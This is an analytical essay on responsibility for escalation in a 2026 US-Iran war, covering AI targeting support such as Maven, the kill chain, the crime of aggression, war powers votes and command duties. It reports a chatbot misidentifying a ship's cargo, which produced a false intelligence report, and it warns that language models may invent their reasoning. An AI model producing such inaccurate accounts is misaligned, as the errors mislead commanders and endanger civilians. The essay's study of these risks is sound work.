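# Who is responsible for escalation when AI speeds up war and shapes command decisions

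## How AI decision support entered command, and what responsibility for escalation means

Military AI decision support is software that analyses intelligence and other data, then offers assessments, targets or strike plans to a person who formally decides. Public argument centres on the Maven Smart System, which the American software company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. US forces relied on it in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, the fighting spread to the Gulf states and Lebanon, and nine months later the two sides have not reached a settlement.

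Observers disagree about who is responsible when a war shaped by AI decision support escalates or goes wrong. Some blame the leaders who chose to fight, some the commanders who relied on the software, and some the institutions and companies that sped up the fighting. Some also worry that there may be nobody to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

### From drone video to a targeting platform

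Project Maven began in 2017 with a narrow purpose. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a Pentagon team that wanted software to sort through drone footage of Middle Eastern battlegrounds and pick out possible militant hideouts. Google did the early work and withdrew in 2018 after its employees objected, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (CENTCOM is US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East). Palantir took over the work and added more kinds of data, and then tools for planning strikes.

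The platform spread through contracts and licences, most of which predated the war. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year deal in May 2024 to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the large headquarters that run US operations. By January 2026 about 50,000 people used it. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Pentagon official James Mazol told a conference the figure had passed 100,000 by September. In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it a more lasting claim on the budget.

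Maven also handles more routine work than targeting. Terrill (2026) writes in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October 2026 and now files its situation reports through it. A commander may therefore get information about his own forces and the enemy through the same platform.

### One target through the kill chain

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, has described the American planning process in six steps, which Defense One reproduces. Suppose the target is a coastal radar station.

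A commander first asks for options, such as ways to blind the air defences along a stretch of coast. An intelligence directorate then builds a database of thousands of possible targets from satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources. It also keeps "no-strike" lists of buildings such as schools. At this stage, Maven uses object-detection models to mark installations in imagery. It shows these detections alongside radar signals, intercepted communications and military database records on a single map-like display, the "common operating picture". Commanders can then call up targets by type (radar stations, missile batteries, communications nodes, senior commanders) and rank them by strategic importance, according to Klare. The ranking matters as much as the detection because it determines which sites officers look at first.

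All of this depends on the underlying records. If an old entry lists a building as military and its use has since changed, software that combines the entry with new imagery can still identify the building as military. An error of this kind appears to have led to the US strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war.

Next, a specialist called a weaponeer matches the radar station with an available munition. Maven can propose the match, identify the friendly unit in the best position to strike, and draft a course of action, including the direction of attack. A lawyer then advises the commander on the consequences. Software may help with that step too. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence institute, lists estimates of collateral damage among the targeting tasks that AI tools can support. The planning staff turn the database into a war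 plan, and the operations staff issue the orders that send aircraft or missiles to the radar station.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that commanders could now go from identifying a target to acting on it in one system. They once had to consult eight or nine.

After the strike, Maven can review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. A radar station that is still transmitting goes back on the list, and the process repeats. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, thinks this last step deserves more attention. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the biggest risk lies more in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards than in whether a human or a machine decides.

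Accounts differ on what Claude, a large language model from the American company Anthropic, did in Maven. A large language model is software that learns from text to answer requests in ordinary language. Klare dates the merger of Claude and Maven to late 2024 and says the combined system generates and ranks target lists. Defense One describes a smaller role, in which Claude helps to synchronise Maven's other modules and simplifies the operator's work but does not itself recommend targets. It adds that the functions that fuse data and assess damage are older than any language model.

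The two descriptions may be compatible. An officer could ask for a list of missile batteries in a given district, and Claude could pass the request to the modules that hold the data, then put the ranked list they return into words. The language model would not have picked any targets, but if its summary left out a caveat, that could still change what the officer approved.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

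Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Maven does not fire weapons, and Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as promising that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Anthropic made a similar distinction. The Pentagon barred the company after it refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, but by then its model was already part of a targeting platform.

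When an autonomous weapon hits the wrong thing, responsibility is hard to assign because nobody chose that target. With decision support, somebody did approve the target, so the argument is about how much of the decision was really that person's. An officer may make the "final decision" after an hour's study or a few seconds' glance. RUSI notes that several Western militaries require "appropriate" or "context-dependent" human involvement, terms loose enough to cover both. Critics add that tired or hurried officers may accept whatever the screen shows, a tendency known as automation bias.

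### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel struck Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and indirect talks on curbing the nuclear programme then failed, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026*. The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, with President Trump ordering the American strikes. They said they were targeting Iran's military infrastructure, its nuclear and missile programmes and its security forces, and both called for new leadership in Tehran. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, died within the first 24 hours.

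Iran responded by attacking Israel, US bases across the region and sites in neighbouring states. Within days Israel was also fighting Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed movement in Lebanon. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, by attacking ships there.

Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April. On 13 April, according to the Russian magazine Эксперт (*Трамп отказывается от сделки с Ираном, а Тегеран готовится прорвать блокаду США*), Trump announced a naval blockade of Iranian ports. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) covers the diplomacy that followed. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum in which both sides declared a permanent end to military operations and pledged not to start new ones. Later that month the United States accused Iran of drone attacks on two vessels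 and struck back, but negotiators still met again in Doha. In July Trump declared the ceasefire over, as CBS News' *U.S.-Iran Latest* reported, and the blockade, which Washington had suspended after the memorandum, resumed on the 13th.

Since then the struggle has been mainly naval and economic, though the two sides continued to exchange limited strikes in October and November, according to unnamed NBC sources cited by Эксперт. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that on 1 December Trump said he no longer wanted an agreement and Iranian officials spoke of plans to break the blockade. By 4 December, Central Command had redirected 163 vessels, according to that day's edition of *Live Updates*. Iran was refusing to reopen the strait until Washington met seven conditions, attacks on shipping continued, and Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a government.

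AI's role in these events is less certain than their dates. On 11 March Cooper confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, without naming any. Stanley described Maven's functions the next day, and in September he said publicly that it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. (O'Connor dates the same total to the one-month mark; the White House count of 8 April also gives 38 days.) Stanley's statement establishes that Maven was in wide use, but not how many of those targets the software proposed, how many of its proposals people rejected, or how long anyone spent on each.

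Other claims have weaker support. Cooper did not name Claude, and accounts of its use against Iran come largely from press reports. The Pentagon has published no findings on Minab, and officials have given reporters conflicting accounts of AI's role there. Axios cited unnamed sources when it reported that Cooper warned Washington in July that his target list was mostly exhausted.

Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026) describes a sworn Pentagon court filing of 15 June that credits a Grok language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, running through Maven, with enabling strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The newspaper belongs to one side of the war. Terrill reports that US defence officials gave nearly the same tally but credited it to Maven. The claim about Grok still needs to be checked against the filing itself.

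### Tempo and escalation

Tempo is the rate at which a force completes cycles of observing, deciding and acting. People often confuse it with the number of strikes. A headquarters with a very fast cycle might call off an attack on a building that civilians had just entered. Another might drop thousands of bombs on targets its staff had spent years listing. Stanley's 13,000 is a count of targets, so we can't tell from it how long each cycle took.

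Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope, whether or not anyone intended it. Intensity rises when the same opponents fight harder, with heavier weapons or against targets they had previously spared. Khamenei, for example, survived the war of June 2025 but was killed on the first day of this one. Scope widens when the fighting involves new places, parties or means, as it did when Iran fired on the Gulf states and closed the strait. Strategists often call the first vertical escalation and the second horizontal escalation. The two do not always rise together. In the autumn, Washington held back from large strikes on Iran, but the blockade and the attacks on tankers kept hurting countries that had no part in the war.

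Escalation also varies by intent. It is deliberate when a party means to intensify the conflict, as Trump did with the blockade. It is inadvertent when a party acts on purpose but does not foresee how the opponent will interpret the act. It is accidental when it starts with something nobody in charge intended, such as a stray missile. A mistaken target is harder to classify, because the crew means to fire but misidentifies what it is firing at. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Most people would call that an accident, and if Iran had widened the war in response, that escalation would have been accidental too.

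An outsider often cannot tell from the event alone whether a government escalated knowingly or inadvertently. If planners in Washington expected Iran to close the strait and went ahead anyway, they accepted a wider conflict as a consequence. If they thought Iran would not dare, they widened the conflict inadvertently, even if Iran did so deliberately.

Decision support gives uneven help with that kind of judgement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about how people will behave. Whether a given bomb will destroy a radar station is largely a matter of physics, but forecasting what Iran's leaders will do the next morning means predicting human behaviour, for which the centre's analysts warn that nobody has accurate models or directly observed data. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told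 O'Connor that these systems do not address whether more and faster strikes bring strategic success.

Escalating a war is also different from entering one. International law judges the decision to enter an armed conflict, known as the resort to force, separately from how a state then fights. Davenport's judgement that the February attack was illegal is about entry, and it would hold even if every bomb had hit a lawful military target. Likewise, a state can carry out criminal strikes in a war it entered lawfully.

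When fighting resumes after a truce, it is harder to tell whether a decision to fight starts a new war or continues the old one. Washington and Tehran had pledged in June not to begin any military operation against each other, so the decision to fight on in July looks more like a new resort to force than another raid in the same campaign. But the June settlement had lasted barely two weeks before the first exchange of fire, and one could fairly argue that the war had never stopped.

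### Four kinds of responsibility, and four questions

People who say that someone is "responsible" for an escalation may mean several things. The weakest claim is causal, that something a party did or failed to do helped bring the escalation about. An out-of-date database or the weather can be responsible in this sense. Moral responsibility adds that the party deserves blame, which requires an agent able to understand what was at stake and to choose. Legal responsibility is liability under a rule, and it can fall on a state or on a person. Command responsibility, for example, makes superiors liable when they fail to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their control. Political responsibility means answering to voters, legislatures or allies for how things turned out, and it does not require a court ruling. When the Republicans lost the midterm elections on 3 November, Trump acknowledged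 that the war had probably played a part.

Much of the public argument confuses these senses of responsibility. The headline of O'Connor's article describes a war "betrayed by AI", which sounds like moral blame, though the former officials in the article say the software largely performed as programmed. Iran's envoy Gholamhossein Darzi made a legal claim about states when he told the UN Security Council on 24 November that private companies' involvement could not shield the United States or Israel from accountability. RUSI's researchers want individual commanders, analysts and technicians to answer for errors, both in law and in public debate.

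Four questions help to test any such claim:

1. Did the party contribute to the escalation, by acting or by failing to act?
2. Could it have foreseen the result, with the care that its position called for?
3. Could it have acted otherwise, given its authority, its information and the time it had?
4. Did it have a duty to do so?

A causal claim depends only on the first question, while moral blame ordinarily depends on all four. Lawyers look for the duty in a specific rule, and some rules cover people who should have known of a danger as well as those who did. Voters can ignore the second and third questions and punish a leader for bad luck. In cases of inadvertent escalation, the dispute is usually about the second question, whether the party should have foreseen the result, because by definition it did not.

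A hypothetical targeting officer who approved strikes on radar stations in the war's first week contributed to the campaign that Iran answered by closing the Strait of Hormuz, but the closure would very probably have happened without her. She had no say in whether to attack, and her duty was to make sure that the strikes she reviewed were accurate and lawful. The case for blaming her for the closure is weak. She might well be to blame for a strike on a school, though, if she had approved it as a barracks without checking.

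Trump's position is different because American forces attacked on his order, he could have gone on negotiating, and his office obliged him to weigh what might follow. The main question left is what he could have foreseen. Iran's leaders are responsible for choosing to fire on merchant ships, but their responsibility does not cancel his, because blame is not a fixed quantity that the parties divide between them. For Palantir, even causation is uncertain, since nothing that officials have disclosed shows whether Washington, with a slower targeting system, would have attacked later, on a smaller scale or not at all.

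## The view that political leaders answer for entering a war

One way to assign blame is to disregard the software almost entirely and hold responsible whoever had the power to start the war and chose to do so, however much AI their government used. The idea is much older than computers. It appeals to people who agree on little else, including Iranian diplomats who want American leaders put on trial and American senators who want the president to ask their permission before going to war.

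### The argument from authority

The reasoning has four steps.

1. Entering a war is a choice of ends. A government decides that some aim, such as destroying a nuclear programme, is worth killing people for and asking its own people to die for. Nobody may make that choice for a whole country without authority.
2. Only persons and states hold this authority. Constitutions give it to particular offices and assemblies, and international law recognises a right of self-defence that belongs to states.
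3. Software can neither hold the authority nor answer for its use. It occupies no office, and it cannot defend its reasons before a parliament, pay reparations or go to prison.
4. Whoever authorises the war therefore answers for it, whatever advice that person took.

Holding political leaders responsible for entering a war does not excuse everyone else. An intelligence chief who lies to a president is responsible for doing so, although the lie does not remove the president's responsibility for the war.

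In practice, ends and means are harder to separate. A president may want Iran's missile programme gone but hold back because the war looks long and expensive. A planning system that shows him a short campaign with few losses makes that end look easier to achieve, even though it hasn't recommended any end. A defender of the argument can accept this, because a war's likely length, expense and losses are among the reasons for or against it, and weighing such reasons is the president's job.

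"Authority" can also mean either the legal right to decide or the power to give orders that others obey. A general who seizes control of a state and invades a neighbour has the power without the right, and nobody would excuse him for lacking the right. So the argument works best if it covers whoever exercises the power to start a war, with or without the legal right.

Automation poses a harder problem for this view. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe two ways AI could enter a decision to go to war. With decision support, humans remain the "final arbiters". With automated self-defence, a government lets a system respond on its own to an attack, such as a cyber attack, and the response starts a war that no one ordered. The argument from authority still gives grounds to blame whoever chose to deploy the system with permission to respond. But choosing to risk a war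 is not quite the same as choosing a war, and how much blame that person bears depends on how large the risk looked at the time.

### How international law treats the decision

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council can also authorise force. Without a mandate from the Council, the attack on Iran of 28 February could be lawful only as self-defence. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether Article 51 lets a state strike before an attack it expects. Anyone who defends such a strike has to show what the opponent was about to do. Governments might want AI to help make such forecasts.

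A state that breaks these rules owes reparation. The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules of state responsibility in 2001. They attribute to a state whatever its organs do in an official capacity, even when an official exceeds his instructions. This applies regardless of the tools or advice behind the act. If a president orders an attack because of a software forecast, the state has attacked, just as if he had acted on a general's advice.

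Honest mistakes are a harder legal problem. In 2003 the International Court of Justice ruled on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms during the tanker war of the 1980s. The United States said it had acted in self-defence after missile and mine attacks on ships. The judges found insufficient evidence that Iran was responsible for those attacks. They also treated the necessity of a defensive strike as an objective matter, which left the striking state no margin of discretion. Lawyers still disagree about how far this covers a sincere error of fact. The law scholar Ashley Deeks, whose work Erskine and Miller summarise, describes three scenarios in which a state's autonomous system starts a war by mistake. In one, a clash between underwater drones escalates partly because a system cannot interpret a warning shot. Deeks asks what standard of care the state must have met to avoid responsibility.

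Individuals can also be criminally liable. Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, defines the crime of aggression as planning, preparing, initiating or executing an act of aggression that is a manifest violation of the UN Charter by its character, gravity and scale. Its leadership clause limits the crime to people in a position "effectively to exercise control over or to direct" a state's political or military action. This puts the argument from authority into law. The clause excludes soldiers who fight in an illegal war, and would normally exclude intelligence analysts and software engineers. Judges reached a similar result after the Second World War, when an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted senior German generals of waging aggressive war because they had not shaped the policy of going to war, although they had commanded armies in it.

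The clause would fit Trump's role in February very well, but the Court cannot apply it to him. The Statute bars the Court from trying nationals of non-member states for aggression, and from trying anyone for aggression committed on a non-member's territory. The United States, Israel and Iran are all non-members. Only a Security Council referral could override this bar, and the United States can veto one. Even member states can opt out of the Court's jurisdiction over aggression in most circumstances.

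Suppose a court did have jurisdiction, and a leader had attacked because an AI-assisted report wrongly showed missiles being fuelled for launch. A prosecutor would have to prove that the leader knew the facts that made the attack unlawful, but not that he understood the law. If he sincerely believed the report, he might well be acquitted, though his state could still owe reparation for the attack. Relying on software does not shift the decision to anyone else, but it can give a leader a defence he would not have had if he had known the truth.

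### Congress and the president

The United States Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and the president command of the armed forces. Presidents of both parties have ordered attacks without a declaration, and Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 to limit the practice. According to Frudd (2026), in *Senate Kills House-Passed Resolution To End Iran War As Tillis Flips*, the resolution aims to restrict the president's power to order military action beyond 60 days without Congress's approval. The Trump administration has argued that the resolution is unconstitutional and does not bind it.

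The act also allows Congress to order a withdrawal by concurrent resolution, a measure that both chambers pass and the president does not sign. On 23 June the Senate voted 50 to 48 for such a resolution on Iran, which the House had already passed, according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). It was the first time the two chambers had jointly directed a president to remove forces from hostilities under the 1973 act, according to Zengerle's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (2026). The White House said the measure had "no significance", and Trump ignored it.

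He had some legal ground for doing so. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot exercise legislative power through votes that bypass the president, and administrations of both parties have called the withdrawal procedure unconstitutional. An ordinary law would bind him, but he could veto it. The Senate rejected another concurrent resolution by 51 votes to 48 on 19 November. Republican senator Thom Tillis told CBS News that the measure was "just a statement from Congress" (*Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*). Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48* counted it as the 21st war powers vote since the war began.

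Tim Kaine, the Democratic senator who has led many of these efforts, argues that the constitutional position is simple. He said that "only one branch" can declare war, and that both chambers of Congress had told the president to stop or get an authorisation. Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran* that the Democrats, who take over the Senate in January, are also considering using the funding process to stop the war.

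Congress did not authorise the attack in advance, so Trump cannot say that legislators chose the war with him. That makes the case against him simpler, whoever is right about the 1973 act. Legislators answer instead for how they used their own powers once the fighting had begun. The funding decision will be a better measure of that than another symbolic vote, because Congress can withhold money by not passing a bill, which leaves the president nothing to veto. The dispute over who had the right to decide has nothing to do with AI.

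### Three readings of "the decision stays with humans"

People who say that the decision to go to war stays with humans may mean one of three things. They may mean that a human signs the order, so no war begins without the approval of someone in office. They may mean that this person actually judges whether to go to war, which requires some grasp of the evidence, time to think and a real possibility of saying no. Or they may mean that leaders ought to make this judgment, and that a government does wrong if it lets software decide. Records can usually establish who signed, but it is much harder to find out whether that person judged the matter. Leaders who did not do so still had a duty to.

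The argument from authority supports the claims about signing and about duty, because it shows that somebody with authority must give the order and owes the public a proper decision. It provides no evidence that any particular leader made one. State responsibility requires even less, since an attack by a state's armed forces counts as the state's act even if the head of government never approved it. The crime of aggression comes closer to requiring actual judgement, because a leader must have effective control and know the relevant facts, but a leader could meet both conditions and still have considered the decision only briefly.

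In the best-known official commitment in this area, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes the US-China statement as saying that AI systems should not have the authority to launch. On that reading, a president who followed a chatbot's recommendation to launch would not have broken the commitment, because he would still have authorized the launch himself. "Human control" could reasonably mean more than holding that authority.

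Two other texts from 2024 have broader wording. In its guidance on nuclear planning, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. A blueprint that 61 states supported at a summit in Seoul that September contains almost the same phrase. The word "informing" extends human involvement to the intelligence and analysis that reach a leader before he decides. But the blueprint is non-binding, the US-China statement is a political commitment rather than a treaty, and all three passages are about nuclear weapons, so they placed no limit on how Washington prepared a conventional attack on Iran.

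Keating suggests that when people picture a human in the loop, they imagine someone like Stanislav Petrov. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, saw a computerised warning of an American missile launch, believed it was false and chose not to alert his superiors. He is a good example of actual judgement, but he had no authority to start a nuclear war. The leaders who had that authority never faced the decision because he doubted the computer. If Petrov is the model, then requiring a leader's approval is not enough, and people lower down also need the standing to say that the computer is wrong.

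António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Security Council on 24 November that governments must not use AI to evade responsibility and that "the answer must never be 'the algorithm did it'", according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. He was talking about the killing of civilians and violations of international law, though the same rule would make sense for the decision to enter a war. It would rule out blaming the algorithm, but it would not establish how much a leader understood when he gave the order.

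### The objection that AI can shape a decision humans still sign

Erskine and Miller expect humans to keep formal authority over the decision to go to war, but they think this gives much less protection than it seems to. AI sorts the intelligence that reaches a leader, estimates what an adversary will do and projects the results of possible responses. By the time a president chooses among options, software may have determined which threats look urgent and which options look safe. Automation bias makes the president less likely to question its analysis. A language model's fluent prose may add to this effect, because readers take it for the product of reasoning and reflection. In a nuclear crisis, speed and opacity make checking even harder, and leaders could be reduced to "merely endorsing computer-generated outputs".

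A government may also have several such systems. The American intelligence community has 18 organisations, some of which cooperate badly, and each could develop its own tools. A president might then receive conflicting AI assessments, or a single summary that hides the conflict. He would still be in the loop, but he might not know how many systems had shaped the advice he received.

Erskine and Miller fear that people will wrongly think AI frees leaders from blame. If users treat a system as something that could bear responsibility, they may mistakenly let political and military leaders "off the moral hook". Erskine and Miller also argue that a human's signature on a decision does not imply that the human exercised judgment, and I can see no good answer to them on that point. They add that a state that goes to war has to justify itself to its citizens and to other states. If an opaque system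 played a large part in the decision, the government may be unable to give the real explanation, even if it wants to.

In *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, Erskine and Miller wrote in June 2024 that AI had so far had only a "limited and indirect" effect on decisions to initiate war. By January 2026 they were calling more direct contributions "imminent and inevitable", though they acknowledged that this claim was still speculative. Their argument cannot settle whether AI advice influenced the decision to attack Iran, because that is an empirical question.

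Their argument about regulation is stronger. Most of the diplomacy concerns weapons and the conduct of war. For example, the political declaration on military AI that 51 countries signed in November 2023 discussed military AI mostly in terms of weapons systems and tied their use to international humanitarian law, which governs how states fight. The Seoul blueprint went somewhat further by mentioning miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict. An attempt by around 100 countries to negotiate a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons failed in Geneva in November 2026, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). An agreement limited to such weapons would still have allowed a president to consult any software about whether to start a war.

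Defenders of the argument from authority reply that relying on advice is itself a choice. A leader decides whom to consult, how hard to question them and when he has heard enough. Leaders relied on bad advice long before AI. Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war found that the government had presented its judgements about Iraqi weapons with a certainty that the intelligence did not justify. The intelligence services were criticised too, but few people concluded that they, rather than Tony Blair, had taken Britain to war. If relying on intelligence services does not excuse a leader, it is hard to see why relying on an AI program should.

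On this reply, a leader who signs without judging is to blame because he failed to judge. The case against him therefore requires proof only that he signed and had a duty to judge, not that he thought carefully. I find this persuasive when the leader knows that software produced the forecast and has time to ask how reliable it is. He can ask what data the software used, request a second analysis or wait.

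This view is less persuasive when the leader does not know that he is relying on AI. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship that an intelligence report linked to a nuclear weapons programme. The report was "entirely false", according to a CNN source cited in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error.

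The account rests on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon has not confirmed it. CNN did not establish how the error was discovered, or what the officers preparing the operation knew about the report's origin. But if the document looked like any other, an officer who approved the boarding could have read it carefully without knowing that a chatbot was involved. He would have chosen to rely on the intelligence service but would not, in any useful sense, have chosen to rely on the chatbot.

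The reply can still hold in this case if it concerns an earlier choice. Leaders set the rules for their advisers, and they could require every report to disclose any use of AI and require a person to check every AI finding before anyone acts on it. A president who pushed for rapid adoption and neglected the checks would bear some responsibility, even if he never saw the faulty report. But that is a different charge from starting a war without thinking, and many other people helped make the arrangements.

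### How far the blame extends after the first day

On the broadest view, a leader who enters a war answers for everything that follows, even though he cannot know all of it in advance. The Nuremberg tribunal called aggression the supreme international crime because it contains "the accumulated evil of the whole". At the other extreme, one might say that each side answers only for its own acts, so the attacker's responsibility stops wherever the defender makes a free choice.

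Two commissions that set compensation for illegal wars took positions between these. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council made Iraq liable for any direct loss that resulted, and the UN commission handling the claims counted damage from military operations "by either side". Iraq therefore paid for some harm that its opponents had inflicted. The commission that settled claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia found that Eritrea had started their war of 1998 to 2000 unlawfully, but refused to hold it liable for all the harm of the war. It asked whether each kind of damage was closely enough connected to the initial attack, and it gave weight to what Eritrea should reasonably have foreseen.

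Foreseeability seems the right test for moral blame too, because leaders already have a duty to look ahead when deciding whether to fight. In the just war tradition, the body of ethical thought about when war is permissible, leaders must judge whether the harm of the whole war is proportionate to the good it may achieve. They cannot do this without considering how the opponent is likely to respond. Leaders who don't consider it have neglected part of the decision, so their surprise at the response does not excuse them.

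Much of what followed the February attack was foreseeable in broad terms. Iran had fired missiles at an American base in Qatar in June 2025, after the US strikes on its nuclear sites, so attacks on American bases were to be expected. Iranian officials had also threatened for years to close the Strait of Hormuz. No one could have predicted when the closure would begin or how long it would last, but a government planning to attack Iran's leadership and missile forces had ample reason to prepare for it. If Trump had received a forecasting tool's estimate that closure was unlikely, he would have had to weigh it against Iran's public warnings.

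The case against him is stronger for July than for February. By the time he declared the ceasefire over, Iran had already shown what it would do to shipping and to its neighbours. The blockade was a deliberate escalation, so there is little question of whether he foresaw it.

A clash with China over the misidentified ship would have been harder to judge. Nobody in February could have foreseen a chatbot's error about one vessel's cargo, but a war over a nuclear programme, in crowded waters, plainly carries some risk that American forces will stop the wrong ship. Trump would have borne part of the blame for such a clash if leaders need only be able to foresee the kind of harm. If they must also be able to foresee how it comes about, he would have borne much less, and the people who let the report through would have borne more. I lean towards the first standard for leaders, because under the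 second a complicated enough chain of mistakes would excuse almost any of them.

### Iran's charge at the Security Council

Darzi, the Iranian envoy, used the argument from authority to make an accusation in his speech of 24 November. He said that the United States and Israel had used AI as a tool of aggression and escalation in the wars of June 2025 and February 2026, according to Mehr News' *Iran UN envoy warns on military use of AI*. A report by Abna, another Iranian agency, *Avertissement de l'ambassadeur d'Iran concernant la militarisation de l'intelligence artificielle*, has "instrument" instead of "tool". Both words present AI as something people use, which implies that the users answer for what they do with it.

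Darzi said that the United States owes full reparation for its internationally wrongful acts, and that the individuals responsible for crimes against Iranians, including deliberate attacks on civilians, should be held criminally responsible. The demand for reparation follows from state responsibility and would cover an illegal decision to enter the war. Deliberate attacks on civilians are war crimes, and proving them would require evidence about particular strikes and the people who ordered them.

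His factual case is narrower than his charge. He cited reports that Maven and Claude had analysed intelligence, prioritised targets and supplied coordinates, as well as the US court filing about Grok. Even if accurate, these claims concern how the war was fought after leaders had decided on it, and do not show that AI contributed to the decision. That hardly matters for Iran's claim that Washington committed aggression. AI adds nothing to that claim, because the attack would have been just as illegal if planners had picked every target by hand. Darzi also told the Council that new technology increases the risk of miscalculation. That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with his main charge, because a government that miscalculates has not used its instrument quite as it intended.

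The same standard applies to Iran's government. Iran's right to defend itself against an unlawful attack did not include firing on merchant ships from countries outside the war, whatever systems its forces may have used to find them.

Iran says it reserves the right to pursue every available legal avenue, but it has few. The International Court of Justice heard the oil platforms case under a 1955 friendship treaty between Iran and the United States, but that treaty ended in 2019 after the United States withdrew. Iran could accept the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over war crimes on its territory without joining the Court. That would expose its own forces to investigation, and the prosecutor still could not charge anyone with starting the war.

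## The view that commanders answer for how they use AI advice

A president can order a war, but officers make most of the decisions in it, such as which air defences to attack first, how many strikes to launch in a night and which targets to leave alone. Commanders and military lawyers usually hold that the officer who approves an action is responsible for it, whether the advice came from a person or an AI system.

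Admiral Cooper gave the official version of this view in a video on 11 March, promising that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and "when to shoot". He also said that AI tools could cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. The two claims are compatible if the software speeds up the sifting of data and officers still have as long as before to decide, but they are hard to reconcile if officers have to keep pace with the software.

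### AI output as staff work

This view treats AI output as one more staff product. The commander of a large force already relies on intelligence officers, planners and lawyers whose work he mostly could not redo, and he still answers for the orders he gives. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* describes a division of labour in which analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review it, commanders decide, and human beings remain responsible for the outcome. A commander can delegate the checking but must still make sure that somebody does it.

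Retired commanders add that better tools can improve decisions. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his command often left information "on the floor" because it had too few analysts. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, draws the line between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Faster intelligence can also protect a commander's own forces. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the head of Air Force special operations credits AI with cutting the time intelligence takes to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

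But software differs from a staff officer in ways that matter for trust. A commander learns over months which of his officers exaggerate, and he can ask any of them where a claim came from. A language model asked the same question may invent a reason. A design flaw can also affect every target the system handles, while one analyst's bad habit affects the targets he works on. A commander who treats AI output as staff work therefore needs another way to learn how far he can rely on it.

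In *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel held three months into the war, Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first ran Project Maven, described how strikes are approved. A three-star general usually decides whether to strike the targets that his staff nominate. He relies on his staff to explain why each target matters, often in a very brief conversation. Extremely sensitive targets may go up to a four-star commander, the defence secretary or the White House. The individual strikes most likely to widen a war may therefore reach political leaders, while the three-star general is responsible for the pace and intensity of the whole campaign.

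### Precautions in attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the legal duty to check. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. They must not launch an attack if they should expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, they must call off the attack.

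For a coastal radar station, this means confirming that the site still houses a radar, checking for homes nearby and perhaps choosing a smaller bomb. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The United States and Israel never ratified the protocol, but both accept that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, requires them to take feasible precautions.

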